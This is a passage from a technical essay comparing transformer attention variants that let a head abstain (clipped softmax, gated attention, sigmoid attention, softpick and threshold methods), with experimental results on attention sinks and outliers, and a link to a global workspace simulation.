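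The head computes its scores from vectors that have gone through layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. An entry can therefore stand out only by being much larger than the other entries in the same vector. The table shows what happens if 767 of BERT's 768 entries have a size of 1 and the remaining one is an outlier. (It ignores the fact that layer normalisation also subtracts the mean.)

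| Outlier before normalisation | Outlier after | Every other entry after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 |

Increasing the outlier from 10 to 100 less than triples its value after normalisation. The preceding feed-forward layer must therefore produce a very large entry to have a moderate effect on the scores.

Because softmax never reaches exactly zero, a larger gap always brings the head slightly closer to a perfect no-op, so the outliers tend to keep growing as long as training continues.

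In the table, growth beyond 100 hardly changes the outlier but shrinks everything else, so all tokens with the same outlier have nearly the same vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports such near-constant vectors in several Llama and Qwen models and describes them as implicit parameters, which the heads can use to create sinks. In Llama 2-7B, an early feed-forward layer adds the outliers, and another near the end cancels them by adding similar amounts with the opposite sign.

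This explains how no-ops can produce outliers, but a sink can form without them. Fesser and colleagues show that, in a simplified head, either a longer sink vector or larger query and key matrices can raise the sink's score. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a change to the attention mask strengthened the sink on the first token while the vectors became much shorter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the outliers but kept the sinks by changing where the model normalises its vectors.

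### Clipped softmax

The first proposal stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from zero to one and then cuts off whatever falls outside it:

$$a'_j = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_j + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the ordinary softmax weight, and the designer chooses $\gamma \le 0$ and $\zeta \ge 1$. The clip function replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.

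Suppose $\gamma$ is −0.03 and $\zeta$ is 1. Each weight is multiplied by 1.03 and then reduced by 0.03, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and a weight of 0.02 becomes negative and is clipped to zero. Any weight below 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, becomes zero in this way. If 35 items have equal weights, each gets 0.0286, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs exactly zero. With 34 items, each gets 0.0294 and stays slightly above zero after clipping, although the new weights add up to only 0.01.

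Clipping lets a head select nothing with only a finite gap in scores. It also removes the pressure for outliers to grow, because no gradient passes through a weight that has been clipped to zero.

However, clipping can't distinguish uniformly poor matches from uniformly good ones, because softmax has already discarded the overall level of the scores. The head gives zero weight to 35 items that all score 10, just as it does to 35 that all score −10. If one of the 35 poor matches scores −2 instead of −10, it gets about 99% of the weight, even after clipping. So a head with clipped softmax selects nothing when no item stands out, whether or not the items match well. In the trigger task, for example, the head should average all the tokens at the trigger, but with this setting, clipping would reduce 35 or more equal weights to zero.

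The threshold also has to suit the length of the text. With 128 tokens, the average weight is 0.0078, so a $\gamma$ of −0.003 zeroes only weights well below average. In BERT, this setting left the outliers almost as large as before, while −0.03 nearly eliminated them. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore tried setting $\gamma$ to $-\alpha/T$, where *T* is the number of tokens, so that a weight stays above zero only if it is more than roughly $\alpha$ times the average. In a six-layer BERT, values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 worked well for texts of 32 to 256 tokens.

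### Gated attention

The second proposal leaves the weights alone and scales the result:

$$o = \sigma(g)\,(a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n)$$

Each head has its own gate $\sigma(g)$, the sigmoid of a number *g* that a small learned function computes from the vector at the query's position. The simplest version of this function has only 65 parameters per head in BERT.

In gated attention, the softmax weights still sum to one, but the gate can then scale the output close to zero. In the first section's example, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of 7.8. If *g* is −5, the gate is 0.007 and the output falls to about 0.05. Item A still has two thirds of the attention weight, but almost none of its value reaches the residual stream.

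A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero either, but its value doesn't depend on the number of tokens. A *g* of −6.9 reduces the output to 0.1% of its size whether the head attends to four tokens or 100,000. A learned sink is less reliable in long contexts, because many poor matches can together outweigh it.

A learned sink is itself equivalent to a gate, as Gollapudi and colleagues proved, but the two kinds of gate respond to different things. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of the same name, rewrites the separate gate as a sink:

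$$\sigma(g)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{-g}Z}$$

*Z* is again the sum of the exponentials of the scores. The extra term acts as a sink, but it is proportional to *Z*. If every score drops by 10, this sink shrinks by the same factor as the exponentials and the output stays the same, whereas a learned sink would reduce the output.

This kind of gate can therefore respond to whether the head is useful for the query's token, but not directly to how well any key matches. For example, the head that connects "she" to a name isn't useful for verbs, so its gate can shut at words such as "closed". At "she", the gate has to open in case the text contains a name. If there is no name, softmax still gives the most weight to the closest match, however poor, and the open gate lets the result through, unless an earlier layer has recorded at "she" that no name is available.

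Such a gate is therefore a poor match for the threshold that controls access in neuronal workspace theory.

### Results for BERT, OPT and ViT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained three small models from scratch with each kind of attention. The models were BERT (109 million parameters), the left-to-right language model OPT (125 million), and the vision transformer ViT (22 million). The scores are perplexity for the language models and accuracy on ImageNet for ViT. The last column gives the average size of the largest entry in the attention layers' output.

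| Model and attention | Score, full precision | Score, 8 bits | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| BERT, clipped | 4.39 | 4.52 | 22 |
| BERT, gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39 |
| OPT, standard | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| OPT, clipped | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63 |
| OPT, gated | 15.55 | 16.02 | 9 |
| ViT, standard | 80.75% | 69.24% | 359 |
| ViT, clipped | 80.89% | 79.77% | 74 |
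| ViT, gated | 81.01% | 79.82% | 80 |

With either change, BERT performed almost as well after 8-bit compression as before, while the standard model became useless when compressed. The small gains at full precision are less convincing, because they varied with the settings and Bondarenko and colleagues chose the best settings for each model.

Clipping and gating account for less of the improvement in the ViT rows than it appears, because both modified models also had a layer normalisation near the input that the standard model lacked. Adding only this normalisation to the standard model raised its 8-bit accuracy to 79.62%, nearly as high as with clipping or a gate. The best gated model without the normalisation still reached 79.16%, so either the normalisation or a gate can solve most of the problem on its own.

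The OPT comparison has a similar flaw. The modified models' normalisation parameters were trained with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. With the same weight decay, the standard model's 8-bit perplexity was 39.46, close to the result for clipping. So clipping didn't help OPT, but it may not have made compression worse either. The gate did help, reducing 8-bit perplexity to about 16 with or without the weight decay.

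Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for why clipping failed on OPT. A fixed threshold may suit left-to-right models poorly, though they did not test this. Every position in BERT attends to the whole text, but in OPT the number of visible tokens grows from 1 to 512. With the OPT setting in the table, equal weights are clipped to zero only from position 44 onwards, so the head can't abstain this way at earlier positions. At position 512, a weight must be almost 12 times the average to stay above zero.

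"Quantizable Transformers" tested only gated attention, not clipped softmax, on larger models. In OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity after 8-bit quantization from 990 to 30. The gated model scored 12.2 before quantization, so quantization still did a lot of damage.

The success with OPT also complicates the conclusion of Kaul and colleagues that sinks and outliers need separate solutions. Without the weight decay, the best gated model's kurtosis was 24, compared with 1,777 for the standard model, and both used a version of the Adam algorithm that Kaul and colleagues blame for most outliers. (The two teams measured kurtosis at different points in the network, so this isn't a direct contradiction.)

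### Gates in larger language models

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of gates, covering over 30 variants. Most were mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which process each token. The others were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens.

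They tried gates at five points: the queries, the keys, the values, each head's output, and the attention layer's output after the last matrix combines the heads. Gating each head's output worked best. In the mixture-of-experts model, it lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. Gating the values lowered perplexity to 5.820, and gates at the other three points had little effect. Making the model larger instead helped less, even with twice as many extra parameters as the best gate.

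The best gate has a separate number for each of the 128 entries in a head's output. A simpler version, with one number for the whole head, did nearly as well and added only 1.6 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues also measured how open the gates were on average and how much attention went to the first token:

| Gate | Average gate | First-token attention | Largest entry | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
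| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per entry | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Fixed after training | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Qiu and colleagues call the best gates sparse because most of their values were near zero. The best one let through only 12% of each entry on average.

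The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the query, and it could close. We would expect this from Ran-Milo's proof, which covers gates on the values. A fixed gate can't switch a head on and off, a gate that stays above one half can't produce a no-op, and a shared gate can't close one head while leaving another open. Models with any of these gates would still need a sink for some tasks.

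The output sizes also suggest that the gate took over the sink's function. In the gated model, the entries of the attention output averaged 0.71 in size before the gate and 0.05 after it. The average in the standard model, which has sinks but no gate, was also close to 0.05.

### Long texts

Gating seems to make it easier to extend a model to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with a gate and one without, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, and the ungated model scored 79.5. So sinks did little harm within the length that the models had trained on.

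The researchers then used YaRN, a method that rescales a model's position signals, to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model 31.7. The standard model also got much worse at lengths it had handled well before. At 32,000 tokens, its score fell from 79.5 to 37.9, while the gated model's fell only to 72.9.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the new position signals disturb the finely adjusted scores a sink depends on, while a gate doesn't depend on those scores, but they offer no formal explanation. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the results cover only softmax models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that neither the architecture nor the length matches what companies now deploy.

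### Why a gate weakens sinks

A gate acts after softmax and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it can weaken sinks only by changing what the model learns. The simplest explanation is that a model with a gate does not need a sink. Wang describes an experiment in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a gate that depends on the current token. The sinks disappeared, and the researchers concluded that a sink is an implicit gate, which the model stops using once it has an explicit one.

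*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes the need more broadly, as a need for rescaling. One very large score or entry controls the size of all the others through softmax or normalisation. A gate can directly scale an output down by any amount, so this explanation covers partial updates as well as complete no-ops.

Neither explanation describes how the gate affects training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) examines the gradient, the signal used in training to adjust each number. The gradient for a token's value vector comes from every later position that attends to the token, in proportion to the attention weights. With a sink, gradients from nearly all positions therefore concentrate on the first token. Earlier research suggests that models develop outliers in response to this concentration.

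A gate scales the gradient as well as the output. If the gate at some position is 0.1, the gradient passing back through it is a tenth of what it would be without the gate, given the same error. Kim and colleagues recalculated the first token's gradient in a trained model with the gates removed and everything else held fixed, and found that the gates greatly reduced this gradient in every layer.

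They also trained pairs of models with and without gates. At 410 million parameters, the gate reduced the gradient on the first token's value from 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times. First-token attention fell from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the largest entry in the residual stream fell from 320 to 67. The results were similar at 2.8 billion parameters. All three measures fell together, so these comparisons don't establish which change caused which. The recalculation does show that the gate itself accounts for part of the smaller gradient.

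Kim and colleagues further argue that the gate acts selectively on sinks, but whether it does depends on how its effect is measured. When many positions attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together, creating a strong pattern across positions. After the researchers put all entries on the same scale, the patterns most closely tied to sinks kept 74% of their strength under the gate, while those least tied to sinks kept 95%. In raw size, the gate cut both groups by about the same amount, to less than 5% of their original values.

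Gating does not remove all preference for sinks. Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text marker three quarters of the way through a text. In the gated model, this marker was the strongest sink 99% of the time but received only 8.6% of the attention, compared with 24% in the standard model. Fesser and colleagues found that a gate can even increase the number of broadcast sinks in vision transformers.

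### Which released models use a gate

Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from February 2026, also uses a gate, with a single number per head. The paper *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that this consistently worked better than sinks that don't depend on the input. Developers have therefore built in a null option in two ways, using learned sinks in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash and gates in Qwen3-Next and Step 3.5 Flash.

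Qiu and colleagues report that gates add less than 2% to the running time, although *What Makes Position Zero Special?* notes that computing them takes additional memory during training.

### Does the ability to abstain explain the gains?

A company might adopt a gate because it improves the model, whether or not the improvement comes from abstention. Qiu and colleagues emphasise two causes of the improvement, sparsity and non-linearity. Sparsity includes abstention, because a gate near zero lets almost nothing through. The non-linearity argument concerns two matrices, one that produces the values and one that converts the head's output for the residual stream. With only a weighted average between them, they are equivalent to a single matrix, limited by the head's 128 numbers. A non-linear step between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

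Several variants improved the model without making it easier for a head to abstain. The clearest case replaces the gate with a normalisation of each head's output. This lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847, about two thirds of what the best gate achieved. Normalisation works against a no-op, because it scales a tiny output back up to standard size. (A head could still use a sink to output the same vector every time, which later layers could learn to ignore.)

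The gate that never goes below 0.5 can at most halve an output, but it still achieved nearly half of the unrestricted gate's improvement in perplexity. The remaining improvement, about 0.14, is a rough estimate of the benefit of letting the gate close.

The fixed gate achieved about 40% of the full gain, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to non-linearity. But once training ends, a fixed gate only multiplies each entry by a constant, and one could build those constants into the next matrix without changing the model's output. The gate therefore adds no non-linearity and doesn't let attention select nothing. Its benefit must come from its effect on training or from chance differences between runs, which we can't rule out because Qiu and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these variants.

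They also point out that a gate after the second matrix has almost no effect, as the non-linearity argument predicts. The abstention account predicts this too, because that matrix has already mixed the heads, so a gate after it can't switch off an individual head.

The gate also makes training more stable, but its advantage doesn't come mainly from allowing higher learning rates. In trillion-token training runs with 48-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter models, the standard model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated one trained normally. At a lower rate, where both trained successfully, the gated model's perplexity was 7.10 and the standard model's was 7.36. The higher rate lowered the gated model's perplexity only to 7.08. In a shorter experiment, extra normalisation let the standard model train at the high rate, but its perplexity was still 7.41, compared with 7.33 for the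 gated model.

Smaller outliers don't fully explain the stability either. When Qiu and colleagues limited the size of the numbers entering the residual stream, the standard model still failed to train at the high learning rate.

How much a gate helps depends on training conditions. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from random starting parameters of either the usual size or a much smaller size. Adding a gate, which gives the model a built-in way to abstain, lowered the prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by only about 0.004 with the usual parameters, but by about 0.047 with the smaller ones. The smaller parameters also produced stronger sinks, so Hang and colleagues credit the gate with removing an obstacle that the sinks created.

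Wang tested abstention more directly by giving models a learned sink, which adds little besides a null option. Wang then added a gate that scales each value according to its own content, so it can filter out values that carry mostly irrelevant information. At 10 million parameters, the sink lowered the loss by 0.0185 and the gate lowered it by a further 0.0036. At 350 million, the reductions were 0.0103 and 0.0089. Abstention therefore accounted for most of the gain in the smallest models and about half in the largest. However, the sink's reduction at 350 million has a standard error of 0.0084, so the true effect could be close to zero.

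All this suggests that abstention contributes modestly to the gains, probably because standard models can already abstain by using a sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* provides some support for this, since its methods, one of which strengthens the first-token sink, reached about the same loss as gated attention. A more reliable no-op may help whether it comes from a gate or a better sink.

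## Attention whose weights need not sum to one

Softmax-plus-one, clipping and gates all start from softmax and shrink its weights or its output. A more radical change is to compute each weight independently of the other items.

### Judging each item alone

Sigmoid attention does this with the same function that gates use:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_j}}$$

The weight on item *j* depends only on its own score. Here are both rules applied to the three items from the first section:

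| Item | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Lower score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −8 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | −9 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | −10 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 2.11 | | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

With the values used earlier (10, 4 and 2), softmax outputs 7.8 in both cases. Sigmoid outputs 0.004 for the lower scores, which is a no-op. For the higher scores it outputs 12.7, which is more than any of the three values because the output is a sum rather than an average.

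For a single item, the sigmoid formula is the same as softmax-plus-one. Sigmoid attention therefore weights each item as if it were in a softmax with only a null item.

When the weights don't have to sum to one, though, many small weights can add up to a large total. If 4,096 items all score −5, each gets a weight of 0.0067, but the weights sum to about 27.

### Changing only the normalisation

Gu and colleagues used sigmoid attention to test whether the sum-to-one constraint causes attention sinks. They trained versions of one small language model, with about 60 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, on 5 billion tokens. The versions differed in how they turned scores into weights and in whether they then divided the weights by their total:

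| Weight before any division | Divided by total | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| Product of positive features | Yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| The score itself | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |
| Learned features | No | 0.74% | 3.91 |
| Learned features | Partly | 0.19% | 3.85 |

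The two sigmoid rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the weights are divided by their sum. Forcing the weights to sum to one raised the share of heads with a sink from 0.44% to 30.24% but hardly changed the loss.

The metric can miss a sink when the weights are small, as it can with softmax-plus-one. Gu and colleagues avoided this by dividing each query's weights by their total when they measured sinks in the models without normalisation. The low figures therefore mean that the first token received a small share of the total weight, not just a small weight.

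Sinks don't seem to depend on the exponential. "ELU plus one" equals the exponential for negative scores but is linear for positive ones, and without division it also produced almost no sinks. Applying ELU plus one to each entry of the queries and keys instead, taking the dot products of the results and dividing by their total produced the most sinks of all, even though this method never takes the exponential of a score.

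In the last three rows, weights can be negative. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks disappear when weights can be negative or don't have to sum to one, but these rows don't separate the two conditions. In the last row, the model divides by the absolute value of the total only if it exceeds 1, so a small total stays small.

Several other combinations failed to train, so the table has few matched pairs. The sigmoid result is robust, since the share of heads with a sink never exceeded 0.81% across six settings of the learning rate and weight decay.

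Sinks can form even when the weights don't add up to exactly one. Gu and colleagues also scaled softmax weights to add up to 0.2, and 9% of heads still had a sink. At 0.05, 4.5% did. They show that this scaling has the same effect as changing the initial size and learning rate of one of the head's matrices, so the decline may come from altered training rather than a new ability to select nothing. They also normalised sigmoid weights so that the sum of their squares, or of another higher power, was one, and the first token's vector still became very large. These results fit Ran-Milo's proof, which doesn't require a total of exactly one.

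At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%, and the enormous entries in the first token's vector did not appear. Its loss was 3.10, slightly worse than softmax's 3.07, although it had been slightly better at 60 million parameters. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so a gap of 0.03 in either direction is weak evidence that one method is better.

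### Keeping sigmoid attention stable

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, trained sigmoid models of up to 7 billion parameters at Apple. They identify large attention outputs early in training as the main difficulty. Before training, a model's scores are close to 0, so every item gets a weight of about 0.5. With 4,096 items, the weights add up to about 2,048, whereas softmax weights would add up to one.

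Their main remedy is to add a constant *b* to every score, equal to minus the logarithm of the number of items *n*. The weight then becomes

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+n}$$

When all scores are 0, the total is now almost exactly one, so the model starts training roughly where a softmax model does, but its total can then rise or fall. The constant also keeps many small weights from adding up to a large total. The 4,096 items that score −5 now get a total weight of 0.0067 instead of 27, and 100,000 such items would get the same. In exchange, a match has to score 8.3 among 4,096 items, or 11.5 among 100,000, to get a weight of one half. An item's weight now depends on how many items there are, though not on the other items' scores.

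Speech recognition experiments show why the constant *b* should depend on the sequence length. Ramapuram and colleagues trained models on recordings that averaged 10 to 15 seconds and tested them on ones longer than 30 seconds. With one common way of encoding position, the softmax model got 9.5% of words wrong. A model that learned *b* from a starting value of −10 got 21.8% wrong, and one with *b* set to minus the logarithm of the length got 8.6% wrong. The difference was much smaller with other ways of encoding position.

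Other measures helped in particular settings. Rescaling queries and keys to a standard size prevented sudden jumps in the training loss of speech models. Image models needed a small learned multiplier on each layer's output, without which accuracy fell by about one percentage point. For language models, the constant was enough at first, but not on longer texts. The table gives average scores on nine English benchmarks:

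| Parameters | Text length | Extra normalisation | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Ramapuram and colleagues attribute the dip in the second row to slight training instabilities. They removed it by normalising the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. Sigmoid attention then scored slightly higher than softmax at both sizes, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained 1.13 times as fast.

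Like the normalisation that Qiu and colleagues tried in place of a gate, this normalisation step makes it harder for attention to contribute nothing. If it covers all heads together, a single head can still output almost nothing, but the layer as a whole can't easily do so. Results from the largest successful sigmoid models therefore don't clearly show what happens when attention can select nothing.

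### Softpick

Zuhri and colleagues looked for a function that allows exact zeros but stays closer to softmax. Their softpick function is

$$a_j = \frac{\max(0,\ e^{s_j}-1)}{|e^{s_1}-1| + \dots + |e^{s_n}-1|}$$

Subtracting 1 makes the result negative for any score below 0, and the numerator turns negative results into zero. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore all give a weight of exactly zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero if every score is exactly 0.)

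The denominator still includes a term for each rejected item. With scores of 2, 1 and −1, these terms are 6.39, 1.72 and 0.63. The weights are 0.73, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.93. The third item contributes nothing to the output, but it lowers the weights of the other two.

Zuhri and colleagues include rejected items in the denominator so that training can still adjust their scores. In an earlier version, only positive scores entered the denominator, so a negative score received no training signal. That version did worse on most tasks, they suspect because some heads began to output only zeros and couldn't recover. It didn't remove sinks either. Its weights added up to one whenever any score was positive, so a head could abstain only by rejecting every item.

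They trained softmax and softpick models on texts of 4,096 tokens, for ten times as many steps or more as in their comparison with softmax-plus-one:

| Model | Heads with a sink | Kurtosis | Lowest and highest entry | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million, softmax | 63% | 33,511 | −208 and 240 | 4.5% |
| 340 million, softpick | 0% | 341 | −45 and 36 | 99.3% |
| 1.8 billion, softmax | 15% | 74,457 | −173 and 371 | 4.3% |
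| 1.8 billion, softpick | 0% | 2,193 | −51 and 102 | 95.6% |

Zuhri and colleagues applied the sink metric without first dividing the weights by their total, so the metric could have missed some sinks. But the attention maps they show have no visible sinks, and the fall in kurtosis also suggests that sinks are absent. In one example, a head attends to the first token under softmax. The corresponding head under softpick gives zero weight to every token in one text and attends to a few specific tokens in two others.

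On tasks, softpick kept up with softmax only in the smaller model:

| Task | 340 million, softmax | 340 million, softpick | 1.8 billion, softmax | 1.8 billion, softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (accuracy) | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| LAMBADA (accuracy) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| PIQA (accuracy) | 67.0% | 66.6% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| SciQ (accuracy) | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
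| WikiText (perplexity) | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

The gap in training loss grew from 0.004 to 0.12, and softpick's smaller outliers didn't make up for this after compression. With weights stored in 3 bits by one standard method, softpick had lower perplexity than softmax at 340 million parameters (31.5 against 34.6) but still had higher perplexity at 1.8 billion (21.8 against 19.2).

Zuhri and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss at scale. One is that rejected items shrink the weights of good matches. Each strongly negative score adds almost 1 to the denominator, so an item with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.16 among 100 rejected items and 0.005 among 4,000. With a learned sink, by contrast, many poor matches can make the head output too much. Softpick did no better than softmax at finding a number hidden in a long text, and scaling up the scores with length didn't help.

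The other explanation is that heads stop working. Zuhri and colleagues called a head dead if its output was practically zero on at least 95% of tokens. After 100,000 steps, 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one were dead, down from 17% and 43% early in training. Removing the dead heads more than doubled the smaller model's perplexity on WikiText but raised the larger model's by less than 3%. So some of the smaller model's dead heads were probably specialists that mattered on a few tokens, whereas many of the larger model's heads contributed little. A null option allows both outcomes, and counting inactive heads doesn't show which has occurred.

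### Thresholds that each item must pass

ReLU attention, which solves the trigger task without a sink, rejects every item with a score below 0. In language models, a fixed threshold like this becomes a problem as the input gets longer. With more unrelated items, the highest score among them rises by chance, and more of them pass the threshold.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, raise the threshold as the text grows. They rescale queries and keys to length one, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. With their settings, the threshold and weight at position *i* are

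$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(i+1)}{d}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \max(0,\ s_{i,j}-\tau_i)^2$$

where *d* is the number of entries in each key. With 64 entries, the threshold is 0.38 at position 100 and 0.54 at position 10,000. If the scores of irrelevant items vary randomly around zero and stay within a certain spread, on average at most one of them passes, however long the text. The full method computes a second set of weights from separate queries and keys and subtracts a fraction of it from the first, so some weights are negative.

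In a model with 162 million parameters, 99% of the attention weights were exactly zero, and the first token got no more than about an even share of attention. The loss was 3.119, compared with 3.120 for softmax and 3.166 for plain ReLU attention. On a test of finding one number in 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the method succeeded 15% of the time and softmax 6%. With two numbers to find, it scored 82% and softmax 0%. It's odd that the method did so much better with two numbers than with one, so these results need confirmation.

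Many weak matches can't pass such a threshold by combining their scores, although together they can outweigh a learned sink. But Huang and colleagues also normalise each head's output. If a single irrelevant item barely passes, the normalisation can enlarge its tiny contribution to standard size. A head can reliably output nothing only when every item fails, and the threshold doesn't guarantee that because it can let through an average of up to one item by chance.

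Nakanishi's screening method also compares queries and keys of length one, but each unit learns its own threshold for accepting a match. This threshold doesn't change with the length of the text. If it is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.25 and a perfect match gives 1. A final step limits large outputs but leaves small ones almost unchanged, so weak matches still contribute little. Nakanishi also rescales every value to length one, so no token can act as a sink by having a value near zero.

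Nakanishi compared 12 kinds of attention, including softmax-plus-one and sigmoid, using one 353-million-parameter model for each and keeping the models otherwise matched. Only the model with screening kept both low perplexity and reliable retrieval on texts longer than those in training. A 1.3-billion-parameter architecture built around screening beat a standard transformer on eight of nine tasks, but it also has gates and a different way of encoding position.

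### What happens to competition

If "she" could refer to either of two names, with scores of 5 and 3, softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the weight, so the head's output comes mostly from the better match. Sigmoid gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.95, so both contribute almost equally, because raising one weight no longer lowers the other. A model could set its threshold between the two scores, but this works only if the best match always scores above the threshold and the second best always scores below it.

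Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*, see the loss of competition as an advantage, because competition can narrow a head's focus and make it miss useful information. They also argue that sigmoid attention needs less data to learn. In one setting they analyse, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ for sigmoid but exponentially for softmax. However, the sigmoid proof assumes that a model with sigmoid weights generated the data, so it doesn't show which method would learn faster from the same text.

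Whether competition is a drawback depends on the task. A head that gathers every relevant fact is better off without it, while a head that has to settle on one name needs it. But a head can have both competition and a way to abstain, as the weight on an item A shows:

| Attention | A alone, score −8 | A alone, score 3 | A with score 3, rival with score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
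| Softmax-plus-one | 0.0003 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0003 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Softpick | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Abstention requires only that the total weight can fall to zero or close to it, while competition requires that a strong item lowers the weights of others. Softmax-plus-one and softpick meet both conditions because they keep a shared denominator, but that denominator also makes them sensitive to large numbers of poor matches. In sigmoid attention and the threshold methods, the scores of poor matches don't change the weight of a good one, but this means the weights no longer compete.

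Normalising the attention output can bring back some competition between items, even when the weights need not sum to one. It gives the combined vector a fixed size, so a larger contribution from one item leaves less room for the others. Ramapuram and colleagues needed this normalisation to match softmax on texts of 4,096 tokens, so their 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show that large language models can do without competition altogether.

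## How the human workspace can stay empty

The neuronal version of global workspace theory, like softmax-plus-one and softpick, involves competition that can end without a winner. It is harder to establish whether an awake person's workspace is ever completely empty. Most of the evidence comes from people who report that nothing was on their mind.

### A simulated workspace

In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a small network with four levels. The lowest level stands for an early sensory area, and the higher ones for areas with more long-range connections. Each level has two columns of 120 simulated neurons, one for each of two possible stimuli. Columns excite the next level up and send excitation back to all lower levels, most strongly to columns for the same stimulus. The two columns within a level inhibit each other.

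To present a stimulus, Dehaene and Changeux fed current into the lowest level of the network for a set time. If the stimulus was very short, a wave of activity moved up through the levels and soon died away. With a slightly longer stimulus, the higher levels became active enough to excite the lower ones in return. In this process, called ignition, the levels kept each other firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds, long after the stimulus had ended. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the downward connections, the upward wave remained but the network never ignited.

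In the simulation, ignition ends because each spike makes a neuron slightly less ready to fire again. Without this fatigue, the activity continues almost indefinitely, so its duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on the chosen settings.

The shortest stimulus that could ignite the network depended on a signal that stands for arousal, the brain's general level of wakefulness:

| Strength of the arousal signal (µA/cm²) | Shortest stimulus that could ignite the network |
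|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 ms |
| 0.8 | 15 ms |
| 0.6 | More than 30 ms |
| Lower still | None, however long or intense |

The short stimuli failed because the loop between the levels never started. Competition played no part, since each run had only one stimulus. The network also needs no equivalent of an attention sink, because it returns to its resting state.

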